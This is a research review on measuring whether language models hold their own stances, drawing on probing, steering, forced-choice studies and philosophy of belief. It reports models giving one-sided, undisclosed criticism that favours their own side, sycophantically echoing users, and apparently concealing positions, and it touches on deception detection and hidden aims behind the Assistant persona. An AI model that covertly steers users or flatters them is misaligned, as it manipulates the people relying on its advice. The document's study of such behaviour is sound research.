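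A more serious concern is that probes may rely on the visible text of the answers. When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions instead of judging them, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness better than a probe did. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.95 for the text features and 0.82 for the probe. The *Inside-Out* probe may also have learned partly what an answer from the dataset looks like, because its correct training examples matched the dataset's wording exactly, while its wrong ones were sampled from a model at a temperature of 2.

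How much a model's activations improve error prediction seems to depend on the task. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to an error predictor based on the model's output. The AUC rose by 0.002 and 0.004 for the two models on one task, where it was already close to its maximum, and by 0.03 and 0.06 on multiple-choice questions. These gains are real but small, so a researcher should check the output probabilities before concluding that a model's knowledge is hidden.

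### From facts to positions

Positions may be easier to find in activations than correctness. Whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as on the model, and *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that a model need not represent whether its answer is correct. In its experiments, activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt. A refusal, by contrast, is the model's own decision, so something in the activations must produce it. Something in the activations must also produce the side a model takes on a contested question. It would be more surprising if the activations indicated one side while the reply supported the other or neither.

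Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, looked for such cases with 220 contested questions about public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software choices and how far to trust AI. They wrote two opposing answers to each question and gave it to six models in four framings:

- Forced choice: the model reads both answers and says which it would choose if it had to.
- Advocacy: the user asks for the strongest argument for one answer.
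- Hypothetical: the user says that someone has asked them the question, leans toward one answer, and asks for help thinking it through.
- Advice: the user faces the decision personally, leans toward one answer, and asks for the same help.

Each prompt started a new conversation, so the forced choice could not directly influence the other replies. The researchers treated the side a model picked in the forced choice as its own position. Two other models then rated how strongly each reply supported one side, from −4 to +4. A positive rating here means support for the side the model had chosen.

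Two scores summarize a pair of replies to the same question. If s₁ is the rating when the prompt favors the model's side and s₂ is the rating when it favors the other side, then

own influence = (s₁ + s₂) / 2

ask influence = (s₁ − s₂) / 2

| s₁ | s₂ | Own influence | Ask influence | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | −4 | 0 | 4 | Supports whatever the user favors |
| +4 | +4 | 4 | 0 | Supports its own side regardless |
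| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Takes no side |
| +3 | −1 | 1 | 2 | Follows the user but leans toward its own side |

For example, Claude Sonnet 5 chose a single shared code repository for a small team over several separate ones. Its reply was rated +2.0 when the user leaned toward the single repository and +2.5 when the user leaned toward separate ones. Own influence for this pair is 2.25 and ask influence is −0.25, so the user's preference made almost no difference.

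### Arguing and advising

In the advocacy framing, all six models argued for either side at nearly full strength. The average ask influence was 3.87 out of 4, and own influence was close to zero. A test that only checks whether a model can make a good case for both sides would therefore not distinguish these models.

They behaved very differently when users wanted help thinking. The table gives the results for the 50 policy questions in the hypothetical framing. The strength of the forced choice runs from 0 to 4, and the last column is the share of replies in the hypothetical framing that reached no conclusion.

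| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Strength of forced choice | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3.37 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 2.84 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 2.69 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 2.76 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 3.03 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT-5.6 Terra mostly supported whichever policy the user favored. Grok often kept its own position. For instance, it opposed canceling student debt whichever way the user leaned. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer usually reached no conclusion. In the advice framing, ask influence fell by about half a point on average across the models, while own influence stayed about the same.

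Models pushed their own side least on policy questions and most on moral ones. Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences between models to training, because the advocacy results show that all six can argue for either side. The inference is reasonable, but they did not compare versions of one model trained differently.

The advice could favor a model's side without the user noticing. In the hypothetical framing, replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when that position conflicted with the model's forced choice, and 16% of the time when it matched. In 85% of all the critical replies, the model did not state its own view.

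The 85% of critical replies counted as undisclosed include openly critical ones from Grok, which gave a clear verdict in nearly every reply but almost never called it its own opinion. A user who reads "No, governments should not cancel student debt" can see which side the reply supports. Replies that appear balanced while making one side look better are more likely to mislead. Claude Sonnet 5 stated a view of its own in 42% of its critical replies, far more than any other model.

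### Reading and changing the position inside the model

Three of the models (Ministral, Qwen and Muse Glimmer) have downloadable parameters, so Pradhan and colleagues could train probes on their activations. Each probe was trained to predict whether the side favored in a prompt was the side the model chose when forced to pick one. The researchers labeled each prompt as a match or a mismatch before the model wrote any reply.

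The clearest result came from Ministral on policy questions. Its replies closely followed the user's preference, but the probe identified the model's own side with an accuracy of 0.88, against a baseline of 0.53. Probes trained on one framing also worked on the others, and probes trained on some topics worked on new ones, so it is unlikely that they had only memorized particular questions or phrases.

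To find out whether the models used this information, the researchers changed the activations while the model read the prompt and wrote its reply, a method called steering. They took the average activations for prompts that agreed with the model's side and for prompts that disagreed, and found the direction from one average to the other. At two layers, they then replaced the activations h with

h′ = h − y × k × Δ × d

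where d is the direction, with length 1, and Δ is the distance between the two averages along it. The value of y is +1 if the prompt agrees with the model's side and −1 if it doesn't, and k sets the strength of the push. With k = 3, a prompt that the model would normally treat as disagreement moves far toward agreement, and the reverse.

In the hypothetical framing, Qwen's average lean toward its own side changed from +1.29 to −1.76. Ministral's replies also reversed, but Muse Glimmer's barely changed. Steering only the conversations in which the user disagreed with the model moved the replies toward the user's side. Steering equally hard in a random direction had little effect.

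Steering hardly affected advocacy. All three models kept arguing for the requested side, although Qwen's replies began to lean slightly toward its own side (from 0.03 to 0.50). Pradhan and colleagues conclude that the models compute their agreement or disagreement in every framing but use it only in some. This would explain how a model can write a one-sided argument on request and still lean the other way when it helps a user decide.

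The evidence that models use this direction in ordinary conversations is weaker. The push was three times the usual distance between agreement and disagreement, so the experiment shows that the direction can control a reply, not that it normally does. Deleting the direction from the activations, which is a more direct test, left the replies unchanged. The researchers suggest that the model stores the same information in several places. That is plausible, but the replies would also stay the same if the model didn't rely on the direction at all. Steering at full strength also garbled about half of Ministral's replies, though steering at half strength moved its replies the same way and left 96% of them usable.

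### Strong and weak positions behind the same silence

Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer both usually give no conclusion when asked about policy, and Muse Glimmer did not state a view of its own in any of 282 policy replies. But when Pradhan and colleagues forced the models to choose, Muse Glimmer took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on only 4%. The researchers conclude that Muse Glimmer generally conceals strong positions, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly has weak ones.

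If they are right, a neutral reply is weak evidence about whether a model has a position. However, Muse Glimmer's own influence on policy questions was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. The model did not measurably tilt its policy replies toward any position it had, so this is not a case of covert persuasion.

### What a forced choice measures

The contrast between the two models depends on a forced choice revealing a model's own position. Pradhan and colleagues write in their limitations that "position" means behavior under their forced-choice prompt, not a belief. They used only one wording for each framing, and the rewording experiments showed that even neutral changes in wording can reverse some forced choices.

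The choices were at least repeatable. Each model answered every forced-choice question six times, and its answers split three to three in only 13 of 1,320 cases. Random choices would have split that way in about 31% of cases, or more than 400. The researchers also balanced the order of the two answers, so a model that always picked the first one would have split evenly too.

A model can consistently choose the same side when told to pick one, even if it would not make that choice without the instruction. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when stating their preferences, and they did so in 48% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. If a model's most likely answer to an open question is "it depends", a forced choice shows which of the two sides it favors, but not how strongly.

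Forced choices are not always arbitrary. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared the choices seven models made immediately on geopolitical questions with the choices they made after explaining their reasoning. For six of the seven, both sets of choices leaned the same way. But the models still had to end with one of two letters, so the comparison doesn't show what they would have said if they could have declined.

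The best argument for the premise is that forced choices predict behavior in other framings, which they would not do if the forced format alone produced them. They predicted which users' positions the models would criticize and, particularly on moral questions, which side the replies would favor.

This argument doesn't work for Muse Glimmer on policy, because its forced choices did not predict its replies there. The strength of those choices is also poor evidence, because all six models argued with near-maximum strength for sides the researchers had assigned. An emphatic reply may only show that a model follows instructions well. The internal evidence was also weaker for Muse Glimmer than for the other two models. Its probe results were above chance but the lowest of the three, and steering hardly changed its replies on moral questions. The claim that it conceals strong policy views therefore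 rests mainly on its forced choices.

The evidence for Ministral is stronger, because its activations carried information about its forced choice even while it was supporting the user's side. But the probe might instead be detecting which side is more popular or easier to defend, if Ministral tends to choose that side. Training the same probe on another model's activations, as Ashuach and colleagues did for factual questions, would help distinguish these explanations.

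Claude Sonnet 5's answers may be mild because it has weak positions on policy, or because its training taught it to write cautiously even when a user insists on a choice. Outside researchers can't use a probe to find out which, because its parameters are not public.

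## What could count as the model's actual stance

Even a researcher who could read every activation in a model would still have to decide which finding counts as its stance, a position that belongs to the model itself and not only to one reply. Suppose researchers ask an assistant about compulsory voting in five ways, tell it nothing about the user, and run each wording 20 times:

| Wording | Share of "yes" answers |
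|---|---|
| 1. Should voting in national elections be compulsory? | 0.95 |
| 2. Should the law require citizens to vote? | 0.90 |
| 3. Is compulsory voting a good idea? | 0.85 |
| 4. Should the state punish citizens who do not vote? | 0.30 |
| 5. Should citizens have a legal duty to vote? | 0.90 |

### Six possible definitions

The simplest definition of a model's stance is its most likely answer to a neutral prompt. That answer is yes for several of the wordings and seems to be no for one, so the definition gives a result only after someone decides which wording is neutral.

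Averaging over many prompts avoids that choice, but the result depends on the mix of questions. Here the average is 0.78. With four questions about punishment and only the first question about compulsion, it would have been 0.43. An average of 0.78 could also come from either a model that says yes 78% of the time under every wording or one that nearly always says yes unless the question mentions punishment.

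A stance could also be an internal state that drives behavior. Researchers might use a probe to find a direction in the activations that separates support for compulsory voting from opposition, and steering along it might change the replies, as it did for Ministral and Qwen on other questions. But they need labeled answers to find the direction, so any doubt about which answers reflect the model's position also applies to the probe. Goldstein and Levinstein examine internal representations and dispositions to act separately in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, and a model could have internal representations without stable dispositions to act.

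If the persona selection model is right, the model's actual stance could be a trait of the Assistant. This view excludes what the model writes when a user asks it to play a libertarian senator. It doesn't explain the answer to the fourth wording, because the Assistant gave that answer too.

Another possibility is that the model's actual stance is a single hidden quantity that predicts many different responses. For example, researchers would infer one number for the model's support for compulsory voting, then check whether it predicts which of two bills the model picks or what it advises a government with low turnout. This definition is the easiest to test because its predictions can be wrong.

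Finally, the model may have no stance. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have them. If so, the model's "yes" isn't a position on anything. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine a milder view, that models pass on human content as libraries do. A library can hold a hundred books in favor of compulsory voting without having a position on it. They defend this view against the objection that models write new text, arguing that new text may inherit its meaning from human writing. But they also argue that the view is hard to reconcile with cases in which models seem to refer to things by new names.

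*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) replies to both by arguing that everyday practice gives some reason, though not a conclusive one, to attribute beliefs and desires to models in an undemanding sense, while claims about consciousness call for more caution. A stance on voting requires beliefs or desires only in the undemanding sense. Even if the outputs mean nothing, most people who ask the first question will still see "yes" as the answer.

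### The argument from the default answer

Many evaluations treat the most likely answer as the model's own. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, measures the surprisal of each point on a rating scale and calls the least surprising one the model's preferred response. This is fairly harmless for Katz's tasks, such as deciding whether a phrase is figurative. For opinions, it relies on an argument with three steps:

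1. A neutral prompt doesn't favor either side.
2. The most likely answer to it therefore comes from the model and not from the prompt.
3. An answer that comes from the model in this way is its stance.

The first step is doubtful because a prompt can favor a side without appearing to. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models usually expect the sender of a plain questionnaire to want the Democratic answer. In the voting example, the answers differ widely between wordings, though none of the wordings mentions a party or a user.

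The second step is true in a sense, but that proves little. When models name an oak in 95% of answers, the habit comes from their training, but it doesn't show that they are in favor of oaks. A general tendency to say "yes" would also come from the model, and it could produce four of the five results even if the model had no view on voting.

The third step assumes that the answer is an assertion. Asserting something presents the speaker as believing it. In Moore's paradox, this is why nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," even though the sentence could be true. The oddness disappears if the speaker is only reading the first half from a worksheet, not asserting it.

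Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, asked 12 models whether such sentences make sense. When the speaker was reading aloud, the share of "yes" judgments rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning on and 40 with it off. For an ordinary sentence, it rose by 6 and 15 points. So the models distinguish assertion from recitation when they judge a speaker, though their reasoning suggests that they often recall a known rule about the paradox. The experiment doesn't show whether a model's own replies are assertions. If a company trained an assistant to give one approved reply about elections, that reply might be closer to recitation than assertion.

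The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that the default answer predicts what most users will get if they use the same wording, and that it is evidence about the model's stance. The default answer can't define that stance.

### The argument from elicitation

People who have seen a model argue both sides of a question often draw the opposite conclusion:

1. For any position, some prompt will make the model state it.
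2. No prompt could make a system with a real stance state the opposite.
3. So the model has no stance.

The first premise is plausible if role-play counts, but much less plausible otherwise. When Alali and colleagues tested models on disputed issues, more than half of the models' positions stayed the same through every change of prompt, including a counterargument.

The second premise is too strong. Actors and debaters state views they reject, and people with firm opinions sometimes change their minds when they hear a good argument. An opposite answer is evidence against a stance mainly when the question has only been reworded in neutral terms.

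It can be hard to tell whether a prompt has made a model play a role or changed what it treats as true. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) used a system prompt to tell Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen under ordinary questioning, and changed its answer only in response to strong contrary evidence or prompts close to a jailbreak. They also tried system prompts from MASK, an honesty test that uses invented scenarios, such as a guard who hides a security breach from the president. With those prompts, telling the model "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. They conclude that some prompts may really change a model's beliefs. The difference could also come from how strictly Gemini follows its system prompt, but this is less likely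 because telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect.

The same kind of follow-up could help with the compulsory voting question. A user could get the model to argue against compulsory voting, then end the exercise and ask again. If the answer went back to "yes", that would suggest the model had been performing, while if it stayed "no", that would suggest the conversation had changed the model's answer, perhaps because of the arguments in it.

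A claim about a model's stance concerns how the model answers across the prompts that people ordinarily use. So even if both premises were repaired, the existence of one prompt among billions that produces "no" would not be enough to establish the model's stance.

### Beliefs as predictions of behavior

Both arguments give too much weight to single answers. Interpretationism instead attributes beliefs and desires based on the whole pattern of a system's behavior. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its behavior well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied the view to ChatGPT in 2025. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarizes Goldstein and Lederman's proposal as "HHH+0", meaning that a model desires to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also has whatever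 goals the prompt adds.

In the voting case, an interpretationist would compare explanations of the model's answers. One is that the model supports a legal duty to vote but opposes punishing people who don't. Another is that it tends to say "yes" unless a question sounds harsh. Both fit the five results, but if the model is asked "Should voting be voluntary?", the first predicts "no" and the second predicts "yes". On this approach, an explanation that keeps making correct predictions of this kind counts as the model's view.

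*AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes several versions of interpretationism. On the constitutive version, having a belief just is being predictable in this way. On the non-constitutive version, the two always occur together but are not the same thing. Supplemented versions add conditions to handle difficult cases, such as an enormous table that stores a reply to every possible question. The table could match the behavior of someone with beliefs while only looking up answers.

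Critics therefore object that the view attributes beliefs too readily. *AI Wellbeing* itself finds that many theories of this kind also attribute beliefs to systems much simpler than a chatbot. Representationalists require more than successful prediction. They hold that a belief about voting must be an internal representation that plays the right part in producing the model's answers, so probing the model's internals would matter as well as reading its replies.

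Behavior can also fail to show exactly what someone believes. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at work and says their keycard is at home. They may believe it is on the bed, believe it is in a coat pocket, or have no belief about where in the home it is, and they would behave the same way at the office. Similarly, a model that believes "compulsory voting is good" and one that believes "most political scientists think compulsory voting is good" could give the same answers to many questions.

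In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers avoids part of this dispute by speaking of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". These terms describe how a system can be interpreted and leave open whether it has beliefs in the full human sense. For someone who only wants to know what an assistant will do, knowing its quasi-beliefs is usually enough.

### One inferred belief behind sixteen answers

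Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the interpretationist idea into a measurement. They asked whether one number, inferred from some of a model's answers about a case, could predict its other answers about the same case. The study, from September 2026, tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains:

- Medicine: does this patient have chronic kidney disease, given age, blood pressure history and other survey data?
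- A social game: is a certain player secretly the werewolf, given the transcript of a game of Werewolf so far?
- Social science: did one version of a survey experiment produce a higher average result than the other?

For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts. One asked for a probability, two asked for a rating or a range, and one asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 asked for decisions under stated conditions. Four gave a probability threshold for acting, four gave how bad each kind of error is relative to the other, and four offered a bet. Smolin and Wilder matched the conditions so that, for example, a threshold of 20%, a missed case that is four times as bad as a false alarm, and a bet that wins four points or loses one all call for the same choice.

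They then assumed that each case has a hidden degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, and that the probability of choosing to act in response to prompt j is given by

logit P(act) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

where logit(z) is the logarithm of z / (1 − z). The values of α and β depend on the prompt but not on the case. Requiring a positive β means that more belief in the disease can never make screening less likely. Without some restriction of this kind, a flexible enough formula could encode any behavior in a single number.

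Suppose that z is 0.25 for one patient, that β is 4, and that the model is equally likely to give either answer exactly when z equals the stated threshold. It will then recommend screening with a probability of 0.99 when the threshold is 10%, 0.76 when it is 20%, and 0.16 when it is 33.3%. The same value of z explains all three probabilities, so the model isn't inconsistent just because it sometimes answers "screen" and sometimes "don't screen".

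To test the formula, Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the three probability judgments and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions ranked correctly, where 0.5 is chance. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower, and their decisions rose only weakly and noisily with the inferred belief.

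Smolin and Wilder also fitted the formula to two domains and two kinds of conditions, then tested it on the remaining ones. Its predictions stayed accurate for the best models but became much worse for weaker ones. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one barely improved the predictions.

Asking for a single probability recovered most of this information. For the best models, that probability alone achieved more than 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. For instance, if the other answers together reach a concordance of 0.90, where chance is 0.50, the stated probability reaches more than 0.86. This may not conflict with GPT-4o's poor estimates of how often it would choose a brand of diapers, because those estimates concerned the model's own choices rather than a fact about a patient or a player.

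A model's stated probability was less useful when taken literally as a guide to how it would act. When the prompt described the decision as a bet, for example, weaker models often needed a higher inferred probability before acting. The strongest models showed little of this effect. Smolin and Wilder suggest that the weaker models can still have degrees of belief, but translate them into decisions differently for each kind of prompt.

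### Why values may be different

These results are the best evidence so far that one hidden quantity can explain many answers, but they concern questions with a true answer. The instructions also specified the model's goal. If a prompt specifies how bad each error is, the only unknown is how probable the model takes the disease to be. Smith and colleagues describe how an observer who knows any two of beliefs, desires and actions can guess the third. Researchers can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, but nobody knows which desires to assume for a language model.

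Researchers studying a model's stance on compulsory voting want to find out its desires as well as its factual beliefs. The model's answer depends on beliefs, such as whether a legal duty raises turnout, and on how much weight it gives turnout relative to personal freedom. Two models could agree on every fact and still give opposite answers. A single number may not be enough to describe the stance, because personal freedom could affect the answer to a question about punishment but not to one about civic duty.

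The 500 patients also differ in obvious ways, such as age and blood pressure, which helps a model rank them similarly under every prompt. Researchers could run a comparable test with 500 policies, but high concordance might only mean that the model tracks each policy's popularity.

Social pressure is another difference. None of the 16 prompts indicated what answer the user hoped for, and the correct answer about a patient's kidneys doesn't depend on who is asking. In POLI-SHIFT, political answers changed with the user's stated ideology. A belief inferred from neutral prompts might therefore predict a model's medical advice to all users, but its political advice only to users who reveal nothing about themselves.

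Smolin and Wilder also note that they tested only single decisions, not behavior over a longer task. This matters for values because what people do over time is often better evidence of their priorities than what they say. Smith and colleagues add that in a pure chat, saying something and doing something are hardly distinct, which leaves little behavior to compare with a statement.

### Stated preferences and choices

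In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) first asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, 100 times with each of three prompts. Then they let each model explore a virtual building with four rooms. One room contained letters on the topics that model had named, such as consciousness. The others contained coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. The model saw previews of all the letters before it began to choose.

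In some sessions, the preferred room cost ten times as much to enter as the criticism room. In others, the criticism room paid ten times as much. The table shows the average number of letters read per session.

| Condition | Opus 4, preferred topics | Opus 4, criticism | Sonnet 4, preferred topics | Sonnet 4, criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coins | 4.6 | 2.0 | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Preferred room costs more | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
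| Criticism room pays more | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

When no coins were offered, the stated interests of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 predicted their choices well. The older Sonnet 3.7 took only 26% of its letters from the preferred room, close to the 25% expected from random choice. Sonnet 4's choices matched its stated interests less closely when reading criticism paid well, because it then read more criticism than anything else.

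The effect of payment doesn't prove that Sonnet 4's preference was false, since people also do unpleasant work for money. But the coins had no use in the experiment, and the models sometimes misunderstood the rules. Sonnet 4 didn't understand that one entry fee let it keep reading in the same room, and it often got stuck in loops. With ten sessions per condition, small differences such as 3.8 against 3.6 mean little.

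The clearest results support only the claim that a statement can predict later choices in some models, so each model has to be checked. A habit of writing about consciousness might produce both the statement and the choice. An interpretationist could accept such a habit as a preference, while a representationalist would want to know more about its cause.

In a second, less encouraging experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave four models a 42-item questionnaire on well-being and made irrelevant changes to the prompt, such as asking for a flower emoji after every word. These changes generally altered the models' answers, though not at random. Most other commercial models refused to take part in 80% to 100% of attempts, so the results come only from models that would answer.

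### Who would hold the view

A stance also needs a holder, and one candidate is the network, meaning the trained parameters that every conversation shares. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers rejects this candidate, partly because the parameters don't change during a conversation and produce very different behavior in different conversations. A particular machine is also a poor candidate, because one conversation can move between data centers and one chip can process many conversations at once.

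Chalmers instead argues that people talk to a virtual entity tied to one conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this entity to an online shopping cart, which remains the same cart even though many machines around the world keep it running.

Beckmann and Butlin agree that the conversation is a strong candidate, but they think a new holder begins if the service switches to another model partway through. The new model receives the text but none of the earlier activations. In one study, Claude was writing a line to rhyme with "grab it", and activations for "rabbit" appeared before it wrote the line's first word. A different model that took over mid-line might have activations for "habit" instead.

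They also propose two candidates based on personas. A mind might be the part of one conversation in which a single persona is active, or the machinery that produces that persona in every conversation. In support, they cite work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction in a model's activations that tracked how much the Assistant liked a task. Activation along this direction was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. When the model took on a malicious persona, it became high for phishing, so the direction seemed to track the current persona's preferences rather than a fixed preference of the network.

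Beckmann and Butlin ran a small test using a conversation that had led Qwen 3 32B to talk as if it were conscious. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten runs. After they shifted the stored activations of its earlier replies toward the Assistant, without changing the text, it called itself a "language model" in all ten runs. The persona therefore carries over partly through stored activations, though this result is preliminary and comes from one model and one conversation.

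The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks none of these is a lasting mind. He argues that several models may produce the replies in one conversation, so no continuous mind corresponds to the character the user sees (described in Keeling and Street 2026). Beckmann and Butlin answer that while one model is running, far more information passes from one step to the next than the visible text contains.

The choice of holder changes what the voting data mean. The 100 runs were 100 separate conversations. If each conversation has its own views, a rate of 0.95 means that 19 of every 20 holders said yes to compulsory voting and the other said no, but it doesn't measure how strongly any of them supported it. If the holder is the network or the Assistant, the same rate describes one holder's tendency to say yes.

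Smolin and Wilder found partial support for both descriptions. They had two models write five lines of reasoning about the same case and then asked for a probability five times after each. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Answers given after a different line of reasoning still helped predict a model's decisions, but answers given after the same one usually predicted them better.

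### Whether anything besides the Assistant has aims

If the stance belongs to the Assistant, something else in the model might still influence what the Assistant says. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is like an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own purposes and could stop playing it. This creature is popularly called a shoggoth and pictured wearing a friendly mask.

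A possibility between these is a router, a simple mechanism that selects a persona. A model rewarded in training for keeping users engaged might learn to switch to a different version of the Assistant whenever a user seemed bored. Users who like arguments might then get an Assistant that opposes compulsory voting, even though no version of the Assistant aims to keep users engaged. Marks and colleagues also consider an actor (a second human-like persona that plays the Assistant) and an author whose story requires the Assistant to change. In either case, knowing the Assistant's traits wouldn't be enough to predict its answers.

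One argument for expecting the Assistant to account for most goal-directed behavior is that post-training may mostly bring out abilities a model already has. Another is that reusing the model's ability to simulate people is easier than building a new source of aims. But reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behavior from scratch, as it did in programs that learned chess without human examples, so longer post-training could weaken these arguments.

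The evidence is mixed on whether the network has aims of its own. Outside the chat format, trained assistants usually continue text much as base models do, with no sign of a consistent aim, which counts against the strongest shoggoth view. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed preferences outside the Assistant's replies in the coin-toss test. It also always changed the subject when it had to continue a list of instructions for making anthrax, although no Assistant was speaking. Marks and colleagues don't think such evidence settles the question. When the model takes a position on compulsory voting, it is safer to attribute that position to the Assistant and leave open whether the network has one.

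### Assessing the voting case

The researchers should first check whether the five results differ by more than chance. If every wording had a true rate of 0.78, the rates from 20 runs would vary with a standard deviation of

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 20) ≈ 0.09

The actual standard deviation is about 0.27. By a chi-squared test, the probability of differences this large would be less than one in a million if the true rates were equal.

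More runs of the same five wordings would therefore add little precision. With 20 runs each, the standard error of the average over wordings is about 0.12, and unlimited runs would reduce it only slightly. Spreading the same 100 runs over 20 wordings would reduce it to about 0.07, if the new wordings varied as much as these five.

The fourth wording accounts for nearly all of the spread. The "yes" rates for the other four have a standard deviation of 0.04, which is no more than chance would produce, so they can be combined. Together they gave 72 "yes" answers out of 80, or 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.81 to 0.95. The fourth gave 6 out of 20, or 0.30, with an interval of about 0.15 to 0.52. Extra runs would be useful here only to confirm that the model's most likely answer to the fourth wording is "no".

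Dropping the fourth result as an outlier would be a mistake, because it may be an answer to a different question. A person can support a legal duty to vote without wanting any penalty. A few cheap checks would help to find out why the answers differ:

| Check | Result that suggests a real objection to penalties | Result that suggests another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Add "with a small fine for not voting" to the first wording | "Yes" becomes much less common | "Yes" stays near 0.95 |
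| Replace "punish" with "fine" in the fourth wording | "Yes" stays rare | "Yes" becomes common, so the harsh word mattered |
| Ask whether people who don't vote should go unpunished | Mostly "yes" | Mostly "no", so the model may avoid saying "yes" whenever punishment comes up |
| Read the 14 "no" replies | They give reasons against penalties | They are vague, or the researchers sorted them wrongly |

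Before running these checks, the researchers can report the rate for each wording, along with the model version, temperature and system prompt. They can say that, when given no information about the user, the assistant usually supports a legal duty to vote and appears to oppose punishment for not voting. They shouldn't report that it is "78% in favor", because that figure describes neither its answers about duty nor those about punishment.

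To attribute a stance to the Assistant, researchers would need that stance to predict its answers to other kinds of questions. If it supports a legal duty to vote, for example, it should say "no" when asked whether voting should be voluntary, choose a bill that creates a duty without fines over one with neither a duty nor fines, and lean the same way when it advises a user who opposes compulsory voting. If it passes the first two tests but fails the third, researchers can justifiably say only that it supports a legal duty to vote when users don't reveal their own opinion.
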